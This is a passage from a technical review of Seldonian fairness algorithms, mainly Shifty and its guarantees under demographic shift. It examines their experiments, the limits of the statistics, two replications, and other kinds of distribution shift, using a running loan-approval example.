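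The comparison with the heavier penalty has the same weakness. The gap of 0.04 is within the tolerance of 0.05, but Thomas and colleagues infer from the standard errors that the gap exceeds the tolerance more than 5 per cent of the time. The standard errors describe how precisely the experiment measured the gap. They may be consistent with a true gap above 0.05, but they do not measure how often new training sets would produce one.

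The fairness constraint slightly reduced accuracy, giving the Seldonian predictions a higher mean squared error than those of the standard methods. Thomas and colleagues warn that their chart is often misread as showing that the predictions became more accurate for everybody. The constraint limits only the difference between the two groups' average errors, so a model that overrated every student by half a grade would satisfy it. In one Seldonian version, the average error for men alone was above 0.025, half the tolerance, which the constraint allows as long as the error for women is close to the error for men.

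### Five definitions of fairness in 250 trials

The classification experiment measured the failure rate directly. Thomas and colleagues trained linear models to predict from exam scores, without using sex, whether a student's grade average was at least 3.0. They ran 250 trials at each of several training-set sizes. Each trial drew a training set at random and tested the resulting model on a larger set drawn from the remaining students.

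They compared strict and quasi-Seldonian algorithms with five ordinary linear classifiers and two methods designed for fairness. One was Fairlearn. The other was Fairness Constraints, by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the covariance between sex and the model's predictions as a substitute for limiting disparate impact. The code for Fairlearn could enforce only two of the five definitions, so Thomas and colleagues gave it equalized odds for the rest:

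| Definition | Limit | Rule given to Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of at least 0.80 | Equalized odds |
| Demographic parity | Gap of at most 0.15 | Demographic parity |
| Equal opportunity | Gap of at most 0.20 | Equalized odds |
| Equalized odds | Gap of at most 0.35 | Equalized odds |
| Predictive equality | Gap of at most 0.20 | Equalized odds |

Both Seldonian algorithms kept their failure rates below 5 per cent for all five definitions at every size. The ordinary classifiers typically broke the limits at every size, even though the limits are loose. For example, an equal-opportunity limit of 0.20 lets a model overlook 10 per cent of the successful men and 30 per cent of the successful women. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints stayed within the limits in some settings, but each broke the limit for at least one definition.

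Some of those failures mean little because the method was not designed for the definition being tested. Fairness Constraints is designed only to limit disparate impact, so its failure to satisfy predictive equality is unsurprising. Equalized odds is a sensible stand-in for equal opportunity and predictive equality because it covers both error rates. It is not a sensible stand-in for disparate impact, since groups with equal error rates can still have very different positive rates. For the three definitions that Fairlearn's code did not support, one of the tolerances in the comparison was 1.0, which imposes no constraint. Thomas and colleagues say they report these mismatched cases to show when a method happens to be fair.

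The failures on small data sets are better evidence. Fairlearn often violated demographic parity on these data sets, and Fairness Constraints often violated disparate impact, though each was built to enforce the rule it broke. Both methods adjust a model until it looks fair on the training data, and both always return a model. The Seldonian algorithms often returned No Solution Found (NSF) when they had few records, so part of their advantage comes from being allowed to return no model. A Fairlearn user could gain the same advantage by testing the finished model on held-back data, and Thomas and colleagues suggest using Fairlearn as a component of a Seldonian algorithm.

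This is the strongest of the failure-rate experiments on fairness because of its number of trials. If the 250 trials were independent, six or fewer failures would show with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below 5 per cent, and no failures would show that it is below 1.2 per cent. The trials are not fully independent, because they all draw on the same 43,303 students, and two training sets of 20,000 would share almost half their records.

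In some settings, the two Seldonian classifiers had low accuracy and returned a model in few runs. With enough data, their accuracy came close to that of the most accurate alternatives, many of which were unfair. Thomas and colleagues call the two algorithms preliminary and expect better bounds and candidate searches to improve them.

### Insulin doses, tutorials and loans

Another 2019 experiment isolates the effect of the constraint more cleanly. In it, a policy decides how much insulin simulated patients with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Thomas and colleagues required that a new policy not make low blood sugar more prevalent than the initial policy did. They ran 200 trials comparing their algorithm with a nearly identical one without the constraint.

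The unconstrained algorithm often proposed policies that increased low blood sugar, even though its objective penalised it. It returned whichever policy had the best estimated performance, and the best estimate is often too high by chance. The Seldonian algorithm did not increase low blood sugar in any trial, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. The two algorithms differ in little besides the constraint and its test, so these are very probably why their results differed.

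Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood, their algorithm for learning from past decisions, on three tasks: choosing tutorials, approving loans using the German credit records, and making decisions about criminal defendants using data that the news organisation ProPublica released. In each task, RobinHood found policies that met the fairness constraints and performed about as well as those of competing algorithms.

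For the tutoring task, Metevier and colleagues invented an arithmetic operation, taught it to each of 2,581 people through one of three tutorials, and tested each person with ten questions. One tutorial deliberately gave men the correct rule and women a wrong one. The researchers then reweighted the results to represent a population that was 80 per cent men, so the harm to women had little effect on the average score. An algorithm that maximises the average could easily choose that tutorial unless a fairness constraint prevented it.

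The loan task was much less demanding. One version allowed a gap of 23 percentage points in approval rates, and the competing algorithms soon met that limit too, because the policies that earned most also happened to be fair. A conference reviewer of the paper by Metevier and colleagues noticed that the baselines' failure rates approached RobinHood's as training data increased. Another reviewer thought that simply using gradient descent, with the fairness constraint added through a Lagrange multiplier, would already do well. On tasks like this, the safety test mainly protects users who have little data.

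### How the shift experiments worked

Giguere and colleagues used the Brazilian student file and the Adult data set, which contains American census records from 1994 and is a standard benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They tested a version of Shifty that uses the t bound, with δ = 0.05 and 25 trials per setting.

In each trial, Giguere and colleagues treated the whole dataset as the population. They trained a model on a uniform random sample of it, then changed the proportions of the groups defined by T and calculated the model's unfairness, g, in the altered population. In the Brazilian data, T was race, and one group's share rose from 0.6 to 30 per cent. Because the dataset was the entire population, they could calculate g exactly, so sampling error never caused them to misjudge a model.

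In the tests of known shift, the algorithm received the deployment proportions. In the tests of unknown shift, it received only intervals for them, and the proportions were chosen adversarially from within those intervals to make the model unfair. This matches the guarantee, which covers every mix within the intervals, but it also means that a failure in these tests does not show that a model would be unfair under a typical mix.

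The comparison included four other methods:

- Fairness Constraints, which gives no guarantee.
- Fairlearn, whose theory limits how severe unfairness can be but, as Thomas and colleagues point out, does not limit the probability of returning an unfair model.
- The ordinary Seldonian algorithm, whose guarantee covers only the training population.
- RFLearn, by Du and Wu, which tries to keep a classifier fair when its training sample misrepresents the population.

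The ordinary Seldonian algorithm is the most useful comparison for Shifty. Like Shifty, it splits the data and tests a single candidate, but it doesn't use Shifty's weights, so a difference in the two algorithms' failure rates mostly reflects the adjustment for demographic shift.

### What Shifty returned

Shifty's models stayed within the fairness limits after the shift, while the earlier algorithms sometimes broke them. The paper gives its results only as graphs. Buchner and colleagues complain that this makes exact numbers difficult to compare, so they published the raw results of their own runs.

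Giguere and colleagues also write that Shifty rarely returns NSF in practice, and that given enough training data it loses no accuracy compared with methods that offer no guarantee. The claim about NSF does not hold in all their settings, since Shifty returned NSF in most trials in some of the Brazilian ones.

The size of the shift explains much of this, since it makes the effective sample size about 15.5 times smaller than the actual one. The following estimates assume the demographic-parity tolerance of 0.15 from the 2019 tests, equal numbers of women and men, and positive rates near one half. Without a shift, a model with no measured gap would need about 450 test records to pass. With this shift, it would need about 6,900, or nearly 14,000 records in total if half go to the candidate search. A model with a measured gap of 0.05 would need about 31,000 in total, which is most of the file.

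An algorithm is right to return no model when it lacks the data to certify one. But a university with too little data would get no model from Shifty until it had collected more records from the small group. The word "rarely" is misleading about how much data a large shift requires.

### How much 25 clean trials can show

If Shifty's true failure rate in some setting is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 25 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁵. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.113, so seeing no failures is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 11 per cent. An algorithm that failed 10 per cent of the time, twice the permitted rate, would still show no failures in 7 per cent of such experiments.

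To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, a clean record would have to be longer:

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

Running 59 trials would have taken a modest amount of computing time. Buchner and colleagues needed 80 hours of computing to repeat the original experiments. If the time grows in proportion to the number of trials, running 59 instead of 25 would take about 190 hours, or eight days, on the same equipment.

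Pooling the settings strengthens the evidence somewhat. Two data sets, two constraints (disparate impact and demographic parity) and two kinds of shift make eight combinations, and no failures in 8 × 25 = 200 independent trials would put the average failure rate below 1.5 per cent. But δ applies to each setting separately, and the average can be low even if one setting fails often. If seven of the combinations never failed and the eighth failed 11 per cent of the time, the average would be 1.4 per cent. The setting with the largest weights is also predictably the most likely to fail, because the t approximation is worst there.

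Trials that end in NSF make the failure rate harder to interpret, because they cannot count as failures. If 20 of the 25 runs in a setting returned no model and the other five returned fair models, the failure rate would be zero, but that result would be compatible with as many as 45 per cent of returned models being unfair. A failure rate of zero in the Brazilian settings where Shifty mostly returned NSF is therefore very little evidence about the models it did return.

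The small number of trials also makes it harder to distinguish Shifty from the baselines. If Shifty had no failures in 25 trials, another method would need at least six in 25 for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided Fisher's exact test. Five failures would fall just short, even though that is four times the rate that δ permits.

The theory predicts a failure rate well under 5 per cent in most settings, because many candidates are fair and the expression tree makes the bound conservative. The experiments are consistent with that prediction, but they were unlikely to detect a moderate departure from it, so the proof is the main reason to trust Shifty's guarantee.

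The experiments, like the proof, assume demographic shift in the strict sense. They reweight a fixed dataset, which changes the proportions of the groups but leaves everything within each group unchanged. Giguere and colleagues chose this design so that any failure would be due to the algorithm rather than a false assumption by the user. This is a reasonable way to check an implementation, but it provides no evidence about how a real population would change.

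### The claim of no lost accuracy

The shift experiments do not isolate the guarantee's effect on accuracy because, as Buchner and colleagues point out, Shifty and the baselines also used different classifiers and optimisation methods. Shifty's original code uses CMA-ES, the black-box search, whereas a method trained with gradients may find a better model from the same data for reasons unrelated to fairness. These differences could also favour Shifty and hide a real loss of accuracy caused by the guarantee.

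Runs that return NSF pose a second difficulty because they have no accuracy, so an average must either leave them out or give them an arbitrary value. Leaving them out limits Shifty's average to the training sets on which it found a model, while the average for a method that always returns a model covers all the training sets.

A cleaner design would resemble the diabetes experiment. It would train the same type of model with the same search, with and without the fairness requirement, and compare the two on the same training sets. It would also report the accuracy of whatever the user would fall back on after NSF, such as the model already in use. Without such a comparison, "no loss of accuracy" describes how a set of programs performed on two data sets and gives little evidence of how the guarantee itself affects accuracy.

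### Two attempts to reproduce the results

Two teams repeated the Shifty experiments in 2023, and *ReScience C*, a journal that specialises in replications, published both reports in the same issue. The teams agreed about fairness but reached different overall conclusions.

Buchner and colleagues ran the original code with small adjustments and got results close to the published ones. The results supported the claim that Shifty reliably guarantees fairness after a demographic shift, but the team could not verify that it does so without losing accuracy. They also tested the claim that Shifty works with any type of model. They judged this true in theory but only partly true in practice, because the published implementation offers only one optimisation method, CMA-ES. They added a second method.

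Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, repeated the published experiments and added a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) and a new data set on diabetes. The symbol ¬ means "not" in logic, and the journal uses the label "[¬Re]" for replications that fail.

The summary that accompanies the code for reproducing Giguere and colleagues' work reports that Shifty never returned an unfair model, including with the new classifier and the new data. It found strong support for the claim that Shifty loses only a little accuracy, about 3 per cent compared with the other fairness methods. It did not find enough evidence that Shifty avoids returning NSF ("No Solution Found") when the training set grows.

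The two teams' findings on accuracy conflict less than they seem to, because the teams tested different claims. Buchner and colleagues tested whether there was no loss of accuracy and could not confirm it, while Agafonov and colleagues tested whether the loss was minor and found that it was. Giguere and colleagues had claimed no loss, given sufficient data, so a persistent loss of 3 per cent counts against the claim as they stated it.

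Whether 3 per cent is minor depends on the task. In the full Adult data set, about 76 per cent of people earn $50,000 or less, so a program that predicts a low income for everybody is right 76 per cent of the time. Good models reach about 85 per cent, a gain of nine percentage points. If the loss is three percentage points, it removes a third of that gain.

Neither reproduction fully replaces an independent test. Buchner and colleagues reused the original program and found it complex, thinly documented and hard to verify part by part. The repository that Agafonov and colleagues published carries the licence notice of the original software, SeldonianML, so their experiments probably share much of the same code. If that code measures unfairness after a shift incorrectly, both teams could have repeated the error. A new implementation written from the formulas would be a stronger check than running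 the old one again.

### Why more data may not prevent No Solution Found

In theory, more data should help, because the margins narrow as the test set grows. Agafonov and colleagues could not confirm this, perhaps because a large shift requires more data than even their largest data sets contained. But the formula that Giguere and colleagues print for the candidate search suggests another explanation.

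Their search minimises the estimated classification error plus the predicted upper bound on unfairness, counting the bound only when it is above zero. This penalty is softer than the one in the 2019 algorithms, which ranked every model predicted to fail below every model predicted to pass. Suppose one candidate has an error of 0.20 and a predicted bound of 0.02, and another has an error of 0.23 and a predicted bound below zero. The first scores 0.22 and the second 0.23, so the search chooses the first, even though it is predicted to fail.

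A second, more important difference is that the printed formula does not double the predicted margin, whereas the 2019 search does. When accuracy and fairness conflict, a search using the printed formula will therefore tend to stop at a model whose predicted bound is almost zero. With an even split of the data, such a model fails the final test about half the time or more.

Adding records does not fix this. The margin shrinks, but this lets the search choose a more accurate and less fair model, which is again close to the limit the test allows. The NSF rate could then stay near one half however large the data set became. Taturyan and colleagues' NSF results on their two smaller data sets fit this pattern, though a lack of data would also explain them.

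The explanation is a conjecture, because the settings in the published code do not always match the paper. Rerunning the same experiments with the doubled margin would be an easy test. If the explanation is right, NSF should become much less common on large data sets.

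## When more than the group proportions changes

The lender's past rural applicants had to travel to a city branch or apply online. New rural branches will reach people who would not have made that effort, and they may have lower incomes or shorter credit histories. Suppose the same model now approves 20 per cent of rural women instead of 30 per cent because different women are applying. The city share falls to 30 per cent, as before, and nothing else changes.

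Women's overall approval rate is then 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.29. Men's is still 0.458, so the gap is 0.168. Shifty estimates it as 0.098 from the reweighted records, because they describe the rural women who used to apply. Even the test's upper bound, 0.161 with 4,000 applicants of each sex, is below the true gap. A larger file would move the bound closer to 0.098, and so further below the true gap.

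The model fails at this city share anyway, so the mistake does no harm here, but it could at a city share of 60 per cent. The reweighted gap would then be 0.056, which a lender with enough records could certify as within its tolerance of 0.08, while the true gap would be 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096.

If the lender is right about what share of future women will come from each group, the reweighted rate for women misses the true one by:

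Σₜ Pr(T′ = t | ξ′) × (change in the average within group t)

The failure probability δ does not cover this error. A change within a group affects the overall rate in proportion to the group's future share, so the ten-point fall among rural women would have lowered women's overall rate by 2 points before the expansion but lowers it by 7 points afterwards. The assumption that people within each group stay the same therefore matters most when the proportions change most, which is often when it is least likely to hold, such as when branches open in new places.

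### What else can change

Barrainkua and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the population's distribution changes and which part stays fixed. Applied to the loan example, with demographic shift in the broader sense used here, the main types are:

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | The proportions of the groups of T | Everything else within each group | More rural applicants, similar to earlier ones |
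| Covariate | Applicants' features and sex | The chance of each outcome for people with given features and sex | Poorer applicants, who repay as often as others on that income did |
| Label | The share of people with each outcome | The features of people with a given outcome and sex | More future defaulters, who look like past defaulters |
| Concept | The chance of each outcome for people with given features | Usually the features themselves | A large employer closes, and people with the same records repay less often |

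A compound shift combines several of these, and Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real shifts are compound.

Demographic shift is a special case of covariate shift when T is one of the features. The distribution of the features changes, but the chance of repaying given all of them, including residence, stays the same. If the data omit residence, the same shift can look like concept shift. Suppose that, among women on a certain income, 95 per cent of city applicants and 85 per cent of rural applicants repay, and that this income is equally common in both places. If the share of women applicants who live in the city falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the repayment rate for women on that income falls from 93 to 88 per cent, even though the city and rural rates stay the same.

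Different kinds of shift affect different fairness constraints. Demographic parity compares the model's decisions across groups without using the true labels, so it cannot be affected by a pure concept shift, which changes only how labels depend on features. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* claims that its own limit on demographic parity has this advantage, but leaves changes in features and groups to future work.

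Label shift can break demographic parity and leave equalized odds intact. Suppose the loan model approves 50 per cent of applicants who would repay and 10 per cent of those who would not, whatever their sex, and that 90 per cent of women and 97 per cent of men would repay. This gives the same overall approval rates as before, 0.46 and 0.488. If women's repayment rate falls to 80 per cent, their approval rate falls to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42 and the gap grows to 0.068. The model's error rates stay the same for both sexes, so equalized odds still holds. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved both results for outcome rates that change by different amounts in different groups. They also proved that a useful classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity exactly both before and after such a change, unless the groups' changes offset each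 other.

However, the guarantee for equalized odds may not hold when the lender expands. The proof requires the distribution of features among people of the same sex and outcome to stay the same, and a change in the rural share can alter it. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of creditworthy women in cities and 30 per cent in rural areas. If creditworthy women are equally common in both places, raising the rural share from 20 to 70 per cent raises the model's overall error rate for them from 14 to 24 per cent.

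Shifty can cover label shift if the user chooses a suitable T. If T combines sex and repayment, it has four groups, and the assumption becomes that the distribution of features within each group stays the same. The lender must then give a range for the future repayment rate of each sex. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the population in the same way. It gives an upper limit on a model's prediction error in any nearby population where the groups have equal base rates. The limits were tight when only the subgroup proportions could change, and looser but still informative when the features within subgroups could also change.

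### Evidence from real populations

In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) examined 1.6 million US census records from all fifty states between 2014 and 2018. They scored how much each variable shifted between states and over time within a state. Between states, race shifted most, with a score of 0.255. Sex, hours worked and type of employer scored about 0.03, and the outcome, an income above $50,000, scored only 0.0001. Over time within a state, the outcome shifted most, with a score of 0.1, and every other variable scored below 0.01.

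A lender that expands into another state may therefore face something fairly close to a demographic shift, while one that keeps lending in the same state for four years may not. Chen and colleagues treat the change over time as approximate label shift. That change would also fit concept shift, because pay rises would have moved people with the same job and hours above the fixed $50,000 threshold.

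Much larger changes appear in the COMPAS records. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (Biswas and Mukherjee, 2020) reports that 33 per cent of white defendants screened in 2013 reoffended, compared with 64 per cent of those screened in 2014. Among black defendants, the share rose from 49 to 71 per cent. Behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so part of the jump probably comes from how the data set was put together. Either cause would violate the assumption, because reweighting by race cannot correct for a change within each racial group.

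A medical study comes closest to separating changes in group proportions from changes within groups. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs of American patients, then tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as accurate if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the American data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

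To find out what had changed, they compared the two data sets one variable at a time, after reweighting the records to balance the factors that influence that variable. The Colombian patients were slightly older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. But the prevalence of some conditions also differed among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex.

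The size of the gap supports the same conclusion. The gap compares age groups with one another, so changing the number of patients in each group cannot affect it, just as the ratio of men to women cannot affect the lender's gap. The sex ratio was similar in both places. Apart from sampling error and differences in age within each band, the whole rise in the gap must therefore come from changes within the age groups.

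In a second case, Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict long stays in a hospital's general intensive-care units, then tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 percentage points in both. After they adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates across ages in the general units, the gap fell to 0.8 points there but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

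### Methods that rest on other assumptions

Several methods allow for changes that Shifty excludes. They differ in what the user has to know and in how much they promise:

| Method | What the user must supply | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Shifty | A range for each group's future share | An unfair model with probability at most δ |
| Bounds for a limited shift | A limit on how much each group can change | A ceiling on the future gap of a given model |
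| Robust training | Features and sex of people in the new population | Protection against the worst outcomes considered, but no limit on the chance of unfairness |
| Causal feature selection | A diagram of causes and of where changes can enter | A gap that stays the same in the new population, if the diagram is right |
| RFLearn | Training data only | No guarantee |

The bounds of Chen and colleagues apply to any existing model. For covariate shift, they write a group's future approval rate as a weighted average over past applicants, as Shifty does, but with a weight ω(x) for each combination of features x instead of each group of T. The weights average 1, so the rate changes by exactly the covariance between the weights and the decisions. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes/no decision with approval rate β has a standard deviation of √(β(1 − β)).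 Adding the largest change for each sex gives:

future gap ≤ past gap + √(β_f(1 − β_f) Var(ω_f)) + √(β_m(1 − β_m) Var(ω_m))

For the loan model, √(β(1 − β)) is about 0.5 for both sexes. If the city share falls to 30 per cent and nothing else changes, the weights are 0.375 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.25. The bound is then 0.028 + 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.28, which is useless because no gap can exceed 1. The true gap is 0.098. The bound could certify a tolerance of 0.08 only if the weights had a standard deviation of at most 0.052, which would keep the city share between 78 and 82 per cent. The bound is loose because it allows for any change in features of the same size, including one that removes the women the model approves and the men it refuses.

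The corresponding bound for label shift is more useful here. If a sex's repayment rate changes by at most B, its approval rate can change by at most B times the difference between the approval rates of people who would and would not repay, which is 0.4 in the example above. If neither repayment rate moves by more than 5 percentage points, the gap cannot exceed 0.028 + 2 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.068. This calculation treats the current gap of 0.028 as known. Starting from its t bound of 0.063 instead leaves room for the repayment rates to change by only about 2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues add that users cannot combine the two bounds to cover a compound shift unless they know more about the population between the two changes.

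*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) measures the size of a shift by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far people's features would have to move. In the worst case, the shift changes decisions for people close to the model's cut-off, because their features have to move the least to cross it.

Some users already have records from the new population but do not yet know the outcomes. A lender in this position that wants only demographic parity can run the model on the new applications and apply the ordinary safety test, because demographic parity does not depend on whether applicants repay.

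Constraints on errors are harder to check without outcomes. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) treat training as a two-player game. One player chooses the model, and the other invents outcomes for the new applicants that make the model perform as badly as possible while staying consistent with averages in the training data. A penalty for unfairness, also measured on the invented outcomes, pushes the model towards equal opportunity. In tests on four data sets with three strengths of artificial shift, the method had the smallest average gap in 10 of the 12 settings. On one data set, the results depended heavily on how accurately the researchers had estimated the weights.

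Reweighting old records by every feature might seem simpler, but the weights quickly become extreme. Suppose that 59 independent, normally distributed features each move by 0.3 standard deviations. The average squared weight is then exp(59 × 0.3²), or about 200, so 4,000 women's records would have an effective sample size of about 20. Reweighting by residence alone leaves about 1,560. (Rezaei and colleagues say that this average is infinite even for two normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different means. It is finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of features.)

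Under label shift, the new applications are enough to estimate the new repayment rates. Biswas and Mukherjee describe a simple way to do it:

repayment rate = (approval rate − 0.1) / (0.5 − 0.1)

The loan model approves 50 per cent of people who would repay and 10 per cent of people who would not. If it approves 42 per cent of the new women, then an estimated 80 per cent of them would repay. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset the model's cut-off for each group until the approval rates match. They tested this only on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, and the estimates are inaccurate if the features of people with the same outcome have changed.

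The method in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) needs no data from the new population, but the user must draw a causal graph showing which variables influence which others and where the new setting may differ from the old. The algorithm then looks for a set of features that keeps both the fairness measure and the chance of each outcome given those features the same in every setting the graph allows. For instance, if the graph shows that rural branches will record income differently, the algorithm may have to leave income out. If no set of features qualifies, it returns no solution.

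Singh and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts acute kidney injury in about 24,000 intensive-care patients. They cut the share of women in the training data from 40 to 25 per cent, and deleted the results of one blood test for half of the patients in the deployment data. Their method left out that test, and adding a fairness constraint then reduced unfairness in the deployment data by 47 per cent, while a measure of predictive performance fell by 0.8 per cent. Both shifts were artificial, so the experiment shows that the method works when the graph is right.

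The method cannot handle a change that directly affects the outcome, such as label shift, and most of its assumptions cannot be tested without outcomes from the new population. It also enforces fairness with Fairlearn, which does not limit the probability of an unfair model. A user could instead run the Seldonian safety test on the selected features. If the graph is right, a bound on the gap in the old population also holds in the new one.

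RFLearn, which Giguere and colleagues included in their comparison, is the least demanding of these methods because it needs no deployment data. However, it does not guarantee that the resulting model is fair.

### Harm that appears after the decision

A lender can approve women and men at the same rate but still leave one group worse off, for example by granting loans that its members cannot repay. ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), an algorithm by Weber and colleagues, limits such delayed harm. The lender records an outcome for each past applicant well after the decision, such as their savings two years later, and requires the group's average outcome under the new model to be at least τ. The constraint function is τ minus that average.

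The records show the results of the old model's decisions, so ELF multiplies each result by the new model's probability of making that decision, divided by the old model's. This works only if the old model had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. It also assumes that a decision affects a person the same way whichever model makes it.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in the American foster-care system. The models predicted who would find a full-time job, and the average later impact had to be no worse than under the old model for both Black and White people, with δ = 0.1 for each. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint, which puts its failure rate below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Methods designed for ordinary fairness definitions always broke at least one constraint. But the researchers generated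 the later impacts from a formula, so the experiment tested the algorithm and not the effects of real decisions. ELF also needed more data than the other methods. It returned no models from fewer than 1,000 records, and with 1,000 its accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with over 90 per cent for the others.

ELF's guarantee fails if the world changes between data collection and deployment, and Weber and colleagues warn that this is more likely when outcomes take years to appear. If a lender measures savings two years after granting loans and then uses the model for three years, its last decisions will depend on the effects of loans granted at least five years earlier. The lender could multiply ELF's weights by Shifty's to allow for a new city share, but this would also multiply the largest weights together. The guarantee would still require people within each group to respond to loans as they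 did before.

### Checking the assumption before and after deployment

As a first check, the lender can run a fixed model on the rural women who applied in each past year and compare the approval rates. It can also compare rural applicants who live near a branch with those who live far away. A difference between them would suggest that easier access changes who applies. The lender should use only the candidate data for these comparisons.

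Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of stability. With 400 rural women in each of two years, a fall in the approval rate from 30 to 20 per cent would be easy to detect, but a fall to 25 per cent would be statistically significant only about a third of the time. Schrouff and colleagues note that their own tests can reveal problems but cannot establish that a variable is stable. A confidence interval for the change is more informative. If the measured rate were 30 per cent in both years, the 95 per cent interval would still run from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 6 points.

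When the lender does find a difference, a finer T may account for it. Suppose that two thirds of past rural women had borrowed before, and the model approved 40 per cent of them but only 10 per cent of first-time borrowers, which gives the original overall rate of 30 per cent. If two thirds of the women at the new branches are first-time borrowers, the overall rate falls to 20 per cent. Splitting rural applicants into these two groups turns a change within a group into a change in group proportions, which Shifty can handle if the lender forecasts it.

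The split reduces the effective sample size. If men's borrowing histories change in the same way, the largest weight doubles from 3.5 to 7, and the effective sample size for 4,000 applicants of each sex falls from about 1,560 to about 1,060. Every further split adds another share to forecast and leaves fewer records in each group.

A pilot avoids much of this guesswork. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, and first running the model there without acting on its predictions. The lender could open a few rural branches, keep making decisions by its existing method, and record what the model would have decided. These records would come from rural women applying at a branch near home, so they could replace the old rural records in the test. The lender would still have to assume that applicants at later branches will be similar.

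After deployment, the lender can measure the gap in approvals directly. If the true gap is 0.168, the lender needs about 500 applicants of each sex to have a 90 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the gap exceeds 0.08. If the true gap is 0.098, it needs about 13,000 of each. The lender can therefore detect a large failure quickly but may take years to detect a small one. These figures assume a single planned check. A lender that checks every week needs a sequential method, such as the betting approach.

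Error rates are harder to monitor because repayment takes time to observe and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender could estimate this by approving a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would have to accept the extra losses.

### Using an assumption that is rarely exact

People within a group never stay exactly the same, so strictly speaking, Shifty's guarantee never applies to a real deployment. The usual reply is that a stated, checkable assumption is better than an unstated one. This is partly convincing, because most alternatives assume more. The ordinary Seldonian guarantee, like any test on held-back data, requires the whole population to stay the same, including its group proportions, so a lender that rejects Shifty's assumption has even less reason to trust the ordinary test.

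But the lender can only partly check the assumption before deployment, because it can compare past applicants with one another but not with future ones. Stating the assumption also does not show how wrong the result could be if the assumption is false.

The lender can extend the guarantee to cover some change in approval rates. If women make up the same share of applicants in each place as before, and no approval rate for women or men in either place moves by more than η, the true gap can exceed the reweighted gap by at most 2η. The lender can therefore subtract 2η from its tolerance before running the test. With η = 0.01, the tolerance falls from 0.08 to 0.06. Even if the city share stayed at 80 per cent, the loan model would then need about 4,900 applicants of each sex, instead of 1,900, for an even chance of passing the t test. With η = 0.04, the tolerance falls to zero. A lender that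 thinks approval rates could fall by ten percentage points among rural women needs records from the new branches before it can rely on the test.
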